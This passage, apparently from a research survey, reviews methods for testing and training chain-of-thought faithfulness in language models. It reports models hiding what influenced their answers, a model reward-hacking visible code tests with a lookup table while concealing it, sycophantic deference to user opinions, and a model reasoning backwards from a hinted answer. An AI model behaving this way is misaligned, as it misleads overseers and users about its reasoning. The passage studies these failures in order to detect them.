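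The objection is right that passing a test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A model could mention "secretly" whenever that word changes its answer and still give a wrong account of how the word mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues accept the same limit for their reversed comparisons, calling consistent behavior necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation.

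The objection is weaker when a model fails the test. Changing one detail of a question is an experiment, so a different answer is evidence about causes even if nobody knows the mechanism. Cheah and colleagues rely on this when they treat observed influence as a proxy for internal computation and reward models for disclosing what influenced them. If Claude Sonnet 4 approves more loans when an otherwise identical application mentions a minority religion, religion affects its decisions, and reasoning that discusses only debts is incomplete.

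The experiment shows that a detail affected the answer, but not how. Atanasova and colleagues note that an inserted word might shift a model's attention to another part of the question, which then determines the answer. They argue that the explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. That seems right for an auditor looking for hidden influences. But someone who wants to know why "grayish" leads the model to conclude that a man is outdoors would learn little from an explanation that only mentions the word.

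An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than a changed one. Suppose a model copies $18 from the leaked answer key to the egg problem, and a researcher deletes the key. The model may now calculate $18 itself, and the key would seem to have had no influence. Changing the key to $26 would be a better test, but a model that compares the key with its own calculation might reject $26 even though it had relied on $18. The researcher would then have to examine the model's computation to find out what produced the original answer.

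## Testing explanations by altering the reasoning or examining the model

Changing the question can show that a detail affected the answer, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To find that out, some researchers keep the question the same and change the reasoning, while others examine the model's activations and parameters.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Many current tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). In one test, the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. In another, the researcher inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. If the answer stays the same in either test, the model probably didn't need the missing text or rely on the mistaken step. In a third test, the researcher paraphrases the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged because the content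 is the same. If the answer changes, the model was using something in the exact wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

The area-over-the-curve score, or AOC, sums up the cutting test in one number. Let $s(x)$ be the share of questions on which the model gives its usual answer after seeing only the first fraction $x$ of its reasoning. Then

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(x)\,dx$$

Suppose two models give these results:

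| Reasoning shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A gives its usual answer | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model B gives its usual answer | 95% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.70 under Model A's curve and about 0.98 under Model B's. Their scores are therefore 0.30 and about 0.02, so Model A's answers depend more on its reasoning. For inserted mistakes, $x$ can be the position of the mistake.

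A low score doesn't show that the reasoning is false. Model B may compute the egg sum before it writes any steps and then write out the same sum, so its text would still describe what it computed. The score is also hard to compare across tasks, because a model that guesses among four choices will match its usual answer about a quarter of the time without any reasoning.

Šekrst reports that Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning seemed less faithful as models became larger and more capable. This may be partly just because more capable models need the written reasoning less.

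Barez and colleagues point out two further difficulties. First, a model may have several ways to reach the same answer. If it explains that the square root of 144 is 12 and a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still recall the answer or work it out another way, so an unchanged answer does not show that the step was unused. Second, edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the missing step mattered.

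### Harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model relies on its reasoning more when a question is hard for it. They started from questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and then:

1. They changed one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The change might be a wrong number or a confident statement of a wrong answer.
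2. They deleted everything after that step.
3. They made the model continue from there to an answer.

The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three models followed the mistake, with their ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
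| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed mistakes more often on questions that were harder for them. The third model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed few mistakes at any difficulty and fits the pattern less closely.

These sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so comparing subjects within MMLU is more convincing. All MMLU questions have four choices, and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of mistake throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

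Jia and Mu also attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of mistake. These figures probably overstate the importance of difficulty, because the analysis treats four groups of tasks as four levels of difficulty, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty. The type of mistake mattered a great deal on one hard task, multistep arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of wrong numbers but only 18.6% of mistakes in words.

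Two people relabeled a sample of the cases without seeing the original labels. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they judged that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for grade-school math, so the order of the benchmarks was the same but the gap was smaller.

If a model follows a mistake inserted into its reasoning, the written reasoning clearly affects its answer. Ignoring the mistake is weaker evidence that the model doesn't need written reasoning, because it still writes the rest of the solution. For example, if someone changes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" to "16 − 3 − 4 = 8", the model may redo the subtraction on a new line and rely on that result. Gemma ignored most mistakes in grade-school math without mentioning them, but that doesn't show that it could have answered without writing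 anything.

### The route through the reasoning and the shortcut around it

Each of these tests needs someone to choose what to cut or corrupt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for measures that would work on any task. They write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer. In faithful reasoning, they argue, information should travel from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, $P \to C \to A$. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut, $P \to A$. They ask for three properties:

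- **Sufficiency:** $H(A \mid C)$ is low. Someone who reads only the reasoning should have little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt should add almost nothing to a prediction of the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing $C$ changes $A$.

They measure sufficiency by having another language model read the reasoning and recording how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties, one method blocks part of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, and compares its answer probabilities before and after:

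$$D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

The first number is large if hiding the prompt changes the answer, which suggests a shortcut. The second is large if hiding the reasoning changes the answer, which suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning.

The other method hides nothing. For each token $t$, it calculates $g_t$, the sensitivity of the answer to a tiny change in how the model represents that token. The share of the total that falls on the prompt estimates the shortcut, and the share that falls on the reasoning estimates necessity:

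$$\frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the reasoning's is 0.6.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on both the uncertainty and sensitivity measures. But hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, so that measure ranked the models in the wrong order, possibly because a model can use a cue straight from the prompt even if it would normally discuss it first. Jia and colleagues also found that the measure based on hiding the prompt becomes unstable when a model is nearly certain of its answer,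 and they prefer the sensitivity measures. With only two models, though, even a random ranking had a 50% chance of being right.

Reasoning can have all three properties and still omit what influenced it. For example, a calculation designed to reach the $18 given in the leaked answer key could have all three, and the reader would not know about the key.

### Training a model to use its reasoning

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul et al., 2024) introduced FRODO, an earlier attempt to make models use their reasoning. One part of FRODO learns to write reasoning steps, and another learns to answer from them. The answering part also trains on altered reasoning that should lead to a different answer, so it does worse if it ignores the reasoning.

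Jia and colleagues need no altered reasoning. They keep ordinary reinforcement learning, including its reward for correct answers, and change only how each attempt adjusts the model's parameters. They tried four versions:

- The update mask stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the training step computes its adjustment.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation alone but stops training from strengthening the direct link between prompt and answer.
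- The CoT gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the adjustment.
- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during the training step, which makes the prompt a less dependable shortcut.

They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with the cue "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, accuracy settled near 75%. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

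All four versions made the number appear in the reasoning more often. This alone is weak evidence, because most guesses were right and any reasoning that reached the right answer would contain the same number. Jia and colleagues also changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. After ordinary training, the copy in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, the copy in the reasoning mattered about as much or more.

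In a second task, a larger Gemma model had to repair computer code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the visible test inputs and their correct outputs. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned the table in its reasoning. With the CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, it often did, while the gradient mask made little difference.

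The models still cheated, but an auditor could now catch them. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning includes the table but doesn't reveal its purpose. It describes bugs in the program and then presents the table as the corrected version.

For a harder test, they trained a Qwen model on math problems without cues and added wrong cues only afterwards. The CoT gradient didn't reduce accuracy or stop the model from following the cues. When the model followed one, the cue appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time by the looser of two measures. Under ordinary training, this rate fell over time.

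This made the model depend on its text and also made the text show more of what influenced the answer. But the leaked-key problem remains, because the reward still doesn't depend on whether the reasoning includes what caused it.

### How Claude adds

Altering a model's written reasoning can show that the model didn't use it, but not how the model reached its answer instead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers by mapping which internal features, or patterns of activation, influenced which others.

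Claude combined several methods at once to add 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues describe some features as working like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others calculated. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

This is strong evidence that a model can reach a correct answer by one method and describe another when explaining it. Barez and colleagues treat it as a failure of chain of thought, but Claude gave this description after it had answered, so it would be safer to call it a false explanation than evidence of what a chain of thought leaves out.

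In another example from the same study, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. Before answering, Claude wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. The trace of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8.

A mistake test might classify this reasoning as faithful. Changing the 0.8 might well change the final answer, because the last step does use that number. The trace shows where the number came from, which editing the reasoning alone would not reveal. But Jia and Mu note that this kind of tracing is laborious and covers only individual examples, so it can't show how often models reason this way.

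### Removing what a step says

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves what the model learned in training intact. Suppose a model explains that a pear floats because it is less dense than water. If a researcher cuts that sentence, the model may still answer correctly because it has already learned how dense pears are.

Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the information from the model itself. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps, adjusts the model's parameters so that it no longer holds the information in one step of the reasoning, then checks whether the prediction changes. Šekrst reports that some steps affected the answer and others did not, and that the method can distinguish them case by case.

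A changed answer suggests that the model relied on the information in the step, but doesn't show that the model got it from the sentence it had written. Unlearning can also be imprecise. If the adjustment damaged what the model knows about floating in general, the answer might change even if the model had never used the pear's density.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove concepts from a model's activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They treat these items, which researchers can often describe in words, as concepts.

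The model answers each question once directly and once after reasoning. The researchers list the concepts active at the moment of answering in both cases, then remove the shared ones from the direct answer. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{r}'$ the activation without the shared concepts and $\hat y$ the model's answer, the score is the drop in probability:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat y \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

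If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before the removal and 25% after, the score is 0.65.

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other concepts had almost none. The amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared concepts mattered. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median $\Delta p$, when 50% would be expected by chance.

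Wang and colleagues also found that concepts behind the answer don't always appear in the written reasoning. For a question about Chinese folk art, the active concepts included one for exam-style text translated from Chinese. But the score covers all the shared concepts in a layer of the network together, so it doesn't show how much that one concept contributed.

They interpret a high $\Delta p$ as evidence of faithfulness, but a model whose reasoning has no effect on its answer could also score highly. Such a model would reach its answer from the question both times, so nearly the same concepts would be active, and removing them would disrupt the answer. The test shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also present after reasoning, but not that the reasoning affected the answer.

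### A detector trained on labeled reasoning

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues introduced a detector called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write later. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same questions and identified the words that best separated the two at each layer of the model and each stage of the reasoning. A simple classifier then uses these patterns to label new reasoning as faithful or unfaithful.

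They tested VERITAS on five sets of labeled reasoning, reading the activations of either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful cases equally, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages for the first two methods come from the five separate results in the paper.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model that reads the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
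| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS did best, but the activations it used came from running finished reasoning, most of it written by other models, through Qwen or Llama. The detector therefore picks up how a text affects a model that reads it. That could be useful for screening, but it doesn't show how the model that wrote the reasoning reached its answer.

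The labels matter just as much. Human experts decided whether the reasoning was faithful in four of the five sets. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to these labels, since people can't see how a model reached its answer. A classifier that Jia and Mu trained on activations was 99.9% accurate with labels from a simple rule but 75.0% accurate with better labels, because much of its apparent success had come from learning the rule's mistakes.

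The fifth set, BonaFide, has a firmer basis for labelling reasoning as faithful. Each piece of reasoning ends in a wrong answer that a cue had suggested, and it counts as faithful only if it acknowledges relying on the cue. VERITAS scored 0.852 and 0.884 on this set, while the cutting test scored 0.537 and 0.522, barely better than guessing.

### Why the measures disagree

The cutting test's failure on BonaFide makes sense because the test measures whether an answer depends on the reasoning, while the labels record whether the reasoning discloses a cause of the answer. An answer can depend on reasoning that was built on a cue but never mentions it.

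The measures also give conflicting results for models that don't need their written reasoning. Suppose a model does the egg sum internally and then writes out the same sum. Cutting the text won't change its answer, so the reasoning looks unfaithful. But the concepts behind the model's direct answer will probably also be active after the reasoning, so the concept-removal test would count it as faithful.

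This may help explain why studies disagree about model size. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models, while Wang, Wang and colleagues generally found higher scores in larger models of the same family. For example, on one set of logic questions, the shared concepts accounted for 96% of the effect of removing all active concepts in Qwen3-8B and 90% in Qwen3-1.7B. Both findings could be right if larger models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

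So reporting that a model is "faithful" isn't enough. A developer can test whether the model uses its written reasoning by cutting or corrupting the text. To find out whether the text hides an influence, the developer has to vary that influence. If the model didn't follow its written reasoning, someone has to examine its internals to learn what it did instead.

### Does a chain of thought count as an explanation?

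Barez and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer without further checks. They worry that many researchers assume otherwise. Using GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, they estimated that 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

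They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer (causal relevance), the answer must come from the reasoning (causal dependence), the text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and the steps must meet the standards of good reasoning in their field (soundness). Completeness doesn't require the text to list every internal computation.

A step in an explanation is causally relevant only if replacing it with its opposite changes the answer. A true explanation can fail this requirement. If a model has two routes to the same answer and its explanation accurately describes one of them, reversing a step on that route might not change the answer because the other route still works.

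The strongest reply is that reasoning can be informative without being complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). As in earlier cue tests, its researchers gave models clues to the answers, but they made some of the clues hard to use. A model can copy a plainly stated answer without comment, but writing down the steps is much more useful when it takes several to extract the answer from the clue. METR found that models using the difficult clues almost always showed this work in their reasoning.

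Jia and Mu's results are consistent with this argument, since Gemma and Llama relied more on their written reasoning when questions were hard for them. Barez and colleagues accept much of the argument. They agree that incomplete reasoning can help a monitor if it reveals some sign of harmful intent, and that complicated misbehavior may require a model to plan in writing.

In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Extra text can thus help a model compute without describing the computation, so a model's need to write before it answers doesn't guarantee that the text describes its reasons.

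Another reply is that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalize. Barez and colleagues answer that people's claims in important settings can often be checked against documents and other evidence, while developers may train a model to hide its aims, even by accident. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, whereas nobody may inspect an employee's brain that way. That seems a good reason to hold models to a higher standard, though with current tools most answers can't yet meet it.

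METR's evidence is most reassuring about influences that take a lot of reasoning to act on. A plan to break into a computer system has many steps, and a model that can't keep track of them all internally has to write some of them down. Acting on a preference for one religion over another takes no such reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion when religion changed its loan decision. As models improve, they will probably also be able to do more reasoning without writing it down. An incomplete chain of thought can still help a monitor looking for an elaborate plan, but it gives a loan applicant little assurance about why the model rejected them.

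## Training explanations to name what influenced the answer

If researchers can test whether an explanation leaves out an influence, they can also train a model on explanations that pass the test. This partly answers Jacovi and Goldberg's point that nobody can supply a faithful explanation as a training example. If a model answers B when the prompt includes a professor's opinion and C when it doesn't, the trainer knows that a faithful explanation of B should mention the opinion, even if nothing else is known about how the model decided.

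### Editing the reasoning to admit a cue

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers. When a cue changed the answer and Llama's reasoning left this out, they made a training example by taking the reasoning Llama had written for the same question without the cue and having Claude Sonnet 4 edit it to credit the cue.

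One question is about a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Without a cue, Llama answered C on the grounds that the law was unconstitutional. The cue suggested that Llama had first leaned toward B. The edited reasoning keeps much of the legal argument, adds "I notice that my initial response suggested option B", and ends in B. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate such examples by supervised fine-tuning, which they call verbalization fine-tuning.

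Training used two kinds of cue, and testing used five others. Among answers that the new cues changed, the share with reasoning that mentioned the cue's influence rose from 8% to 43%.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, it paid for the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Every model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, including one that the researchers had first trained to ignore them. What differed was how often the reasoning hid this:

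$$\text{hidden influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that admit it})$$

After verbalization fine-tuning, 94% of the cue-driven answers acknowledged the cue's influence. Only about 6% of all responses used the cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning.

The 43% is the better measure of transfer, because the reinforcement learning included the five new cues. The rise to 94% is still encouraging, since the flawed reward was not based on honesty. The rate probably rose because Llama had learned to mention a cue mainly when it was about to follow it. Reasoning that mentioned the cue would then have led to the rewarded answer more reliably, so training reinforced both mentioning the cue and following it.

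### Rewarding explanations that predict another answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned simulatability into a training signal. Their method repeats these steps for up to six rounds:

1. The trainers pair each question with a changed version. In the main experiments, the first version contains a cue, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key, and the second doesn't.
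2. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for both versions.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state that the cue influenced the answer. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
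5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Suppose the user's opinion changes a model's answer from "yes" to "no", but the reasoning defends "no" on the merits. The simulator will predict "no" for the second question too, and the reasoning fails. If the reasoning instead names the opinion as the deciding factor, the simulator can predict "yes".

With $x$ for the first question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ for reasoning and an answer that passed, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ for ones that failed, training lowers

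$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term falls as the good reasoning becomes more probable, and the second falls as the bad reasoning becomes less probable. The second term has less weight because $\lambda$ is 0.4. The small number $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The weight $R$ is 5 when reading the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Hase and Potts find these cases by also having the simulator predict from the answer alone.

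Reasoning usually helps the simulator only when the cue has swayed the model, so giving these cases extra weight also trains the model to be swayed. The researchers found that a weight above 5 could make the model follow cues more often.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Hase and Potts count both unreported influences and false reports in one score, the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

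Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognizes as such from the reasoning. The false positive rate is the share of the remaining answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. With 87% recall and 3% false positives, the G-mean is $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} \approx 0.92$. A model that always or never attributes its answers to the cue scores 0.

These are roughly the results for GPT-OSS-120B on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI. Training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false positives below 3%. The G-mean before training was at most 0.35 because recall was 12%, so these figures imply a gain of at least 57 points. The paper reports gains of 31 to 48 points for its four datasets, which conflicts with this, so the size of the improvement on SNLI is uncertain. The improvement clearly came from the reasoning, though, because predictions from the answer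 alone hardly improved.

Unlike Phi-CCT, the G-mean doesn't depend on how often cues change the answer, but that frequency still matters to an auditor. If a cue changes 10 of 1,000 answers, a model with these error rates will report about 9 of those changes and wrongly blame the cue about 30 times, so most of its reports that the cue changed an answer will be false.

Training also raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean much more than describing the test in its prompt did, by 36 points compared with 11. The gain from the prompt shows that the model could already report some influences when it knew what the test would be.

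Rewriting the failed reasoning was important. Without it, reinforcement learning on the same reward took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, while the full method took two. It also did worse on new kinds of cue, at about 67% compared with 81%, and lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187. Hase and Potts report a gain of 27 points for their method and 5 for the older verbalization fine-tuning, though Turpin and colleagues got their largest gain from the reinforcement learning that followed the fine-tuning.

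Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. The training included no reward for correct answers, and the researchers suspect that adding one would prevent this drop.

### Where the gains were small

Cues make the test easy in one respect, because a single sentence in the prompt is the obvious thing to explain. In a second set of experiments, a language model wrote the changed questions freely, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. The trainers kept only questions that the model and the simulator would answer differently, so the simulator had to rely on the reasoning.

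In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had to decide whether "The man is hiking" follows from a sentence about a man with a backpack who looks at white objects on the ground. It answered that it doesn't, because he might be on a street. The changed question puts him on a mountain trail, so the simulator reasonably expected a different answer, but the model still said that it doesn't follow. After training, the model's reasoning on the original question was that the man could just be standing there, and the simulator correctly predicted the answer to the changed question.

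These gains averaged about 2 points of prediction accuracy. The reasoning became somewhat more useful on SNLI and one set of ethical questions. On another set of ethical questions and on law questions, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to guess, whether or not the simulator read the reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU.

Training also helped little with cues *against* an answer. Hase and Potts marked some choices with a comment such as "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These comments changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues in favor of an answer (22%). But training on cues against an answer raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues in favor raised it from 34% to 72%.

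The model fitted its training examples perfectly but did poorly on new questions. The researchers tested the same four comments that they had trained on, so unfamiliar cues don't explain the failure. They point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

### Admitting deference and still deferring

In one of the ethical questions, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. When he complained, she teased him, and he became angry. The question is whether eating it was morally unacceptable, and the prompt includes a line saying that the user thinks the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B answers no with that line and yes without it.

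Before training, the model wrote that taking the donut was rude but minor. Hase and Potts write that this reasoning doesn't mention the user's opinion, but the version they print mentions it in passing, without presenting it as a reason. A program that searched for phrases, like the one Sivakumaran and colleagues used, might have counted this as an acknowledgment, but the simulator needs more than a mention to predict that the answer would change.

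After training, the model first argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate and writes that it would answer yes. It then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

The explanation is now much more useful to people who read it, since they can discard the answer and keep the argument, but anyone who reads only the answer gets the same flattery as before. The reward doesn't favor ignoring the user's opinion without mentioning it over following the opinion and saying so, since both make the model easy to predict. In another example, a comment in the prompt marks the wrong answer to a physics question as correct. The trained model works out the right answer, notes that the comment "seems wrong physically", and gives the comment's answer anyway. It also reasons that it must not show the comment, so a user who couldn't see the reasoning wouldn't learn about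 the comment.

It is less clear whether the new reasoning describes what the model did before training. An opinion could have made the offense seem less serious from the start, so that the model never reached a "yes" to overrule. The new reasoning, in which the model judges soundly and then defers, resembles the examples in which the rewriter added an admission. But the model writes this reasoning before its answer, so training may have changed how it reaches the answer to match what it writes.

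### Mentioning a word only if it changed the answer

Cheah and colleagues trained explanations written after the answer, using a simpler reward. With $\mathcal{I}$ for whether the inserted text changed the answer and $\mathcal{M}$ for whether the explanation mentions it,

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{M} \iff \mathcal{I}\}$$

The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions text that changed the answer or leaves out text that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The text changed the answer in half of the training cases, so always or never mentioning it would average 0.5. This is better than rewarding acknowledgment alone, which encourages a model to mention text whether or not it changed the answer.

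The inserted text was either a random word or an opinion in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." In each case, the trainers gave the model the altered question and its own answer, and had it write 16 explanations. They then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning, using only the explanations.

As in Siegel and colleagues' tests, a program checks for mentions by matching words, which leads to some odd rewards. When "smilingly" was added to a sentence about a model doing a photo shoot, Qwen3-8B's answer changed from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen3-8B explained that the first sentence doesn't mention smiling. That seems to name the influence, but it earned nothing because the word "smilingly" was missing. Inserting "tutorially" into one answer choice changed Llama's answer. The trained model earned full reward for writing that someone wouldn't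 worry about organizing directions in a "tutorially" fashion, which repeats the word without explaining how it affected the answer.

### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model might be able to detect that a word changed its answer and still not mention the word in its explanation. Cheah and colleagues therefore tested detection separately, using supervised fine-tuning to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted text had changed their answer. These models still didn't disclose the influence when asked to explain their answers. They often gave generic explanations, such as that the word had not affected the decision.

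The paper's text gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting opinions and for disclosing them. In its tables, these numbers belong to disclosure. These are the disclosure results, measured by the correlation between influence and mention:

| Model and inserted text | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
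| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often on balanced data, a correlation of 0.664 means mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

In the tables, Qwen's detection figures are 0.552 on random words and 0.592 on opinions, but only 0.115 and 0.132 on new datasets. Llama's detection figures are hard to use because they are highest for the kind of insertion the model had not trained on and identical for training and test questions, which suggests that some rows or columns are mislabeled.

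So disclosure transferred to new datasets better than detection did, but only for opinions. For random words, neither model's disclosure clearly transferred, although the paper describes the transfer as consistent across conditions.

Transfer between kinds of insertion was weaker still. According to the table, training on random words raised Llama's score on opinions from 0.038 to 0.057. The text instead gives the score after training as 0.178 and presents it as a hint that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosure, but the table lists that score for the reverse case, a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. On familiar datasets, training Qwen on one kind of insertion made no clear difference to its score on the other.

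### Labels from a model that has since changed

Cheah and colleagues checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's answers, and kept those labels throughout. But training can change the model's answers as well as its explanations.

Suppose a teacher's opinion moved the original model's answer from A to C, so the label marks the opinion as influential. If the trained model no longer follows the opinion and answers A, the reward would penalize an honest explanation for leaving the opinion out. The model could also earn more reward by changing its behavior to match the old labels. The researchers acknowledge that part of the measured gain may come from this change in behavior rather than from better disclosure, and that they didn't measure how far the models' answers had drifted.

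The problem may also affect the test scores. The paper describes the evaluation as using the trained model's current answers in one passage and the original model's answers in another. If the second description is right, the scores partly measure how well the explanations fit the original model rather than the trained one. Hase and Potts avoid most of this problem by collecting new answers before each round of training.

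The rule has another problem that fresh labels would not solve. If a model copies $18 from the leaked answer key but would have calculated $18 without it, the rule counts the key as uninfluential, so the reward scores an honest admission of using the key as a mistake.

### Training on approximately faithful explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also built their examples from the model's own behavior, but for explanations of a single word. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer to a text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word $w$ blacked out, the word's influence is

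$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

They calculated this for every word and took the one with the highest value. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate". They then fine-tuned two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to name that word when asked. Other versions of the training had the model black out the word or replace it to flip the label (for example, "I love waking up early").

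An explanation passes the test if making the change it implies changes the model's answer. The constructed examples were only approximately faithful by this standard, since many answers don't depend on any one word. On tweets, 30% to 44% of the constructed examples passed, compared with 9% to 34% of the models' own explanations.

Training on these imperfect examples still helped in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On tweets, for instance, the share of named words that passed rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. Models trained to name a word also improved at blacking words out and rewriting sentences, which they hadn't practiced. Only naming words transferred reliably to new tasks, and the gains were small, at 4 to 7 percentage points for the larger model trained on tweets.

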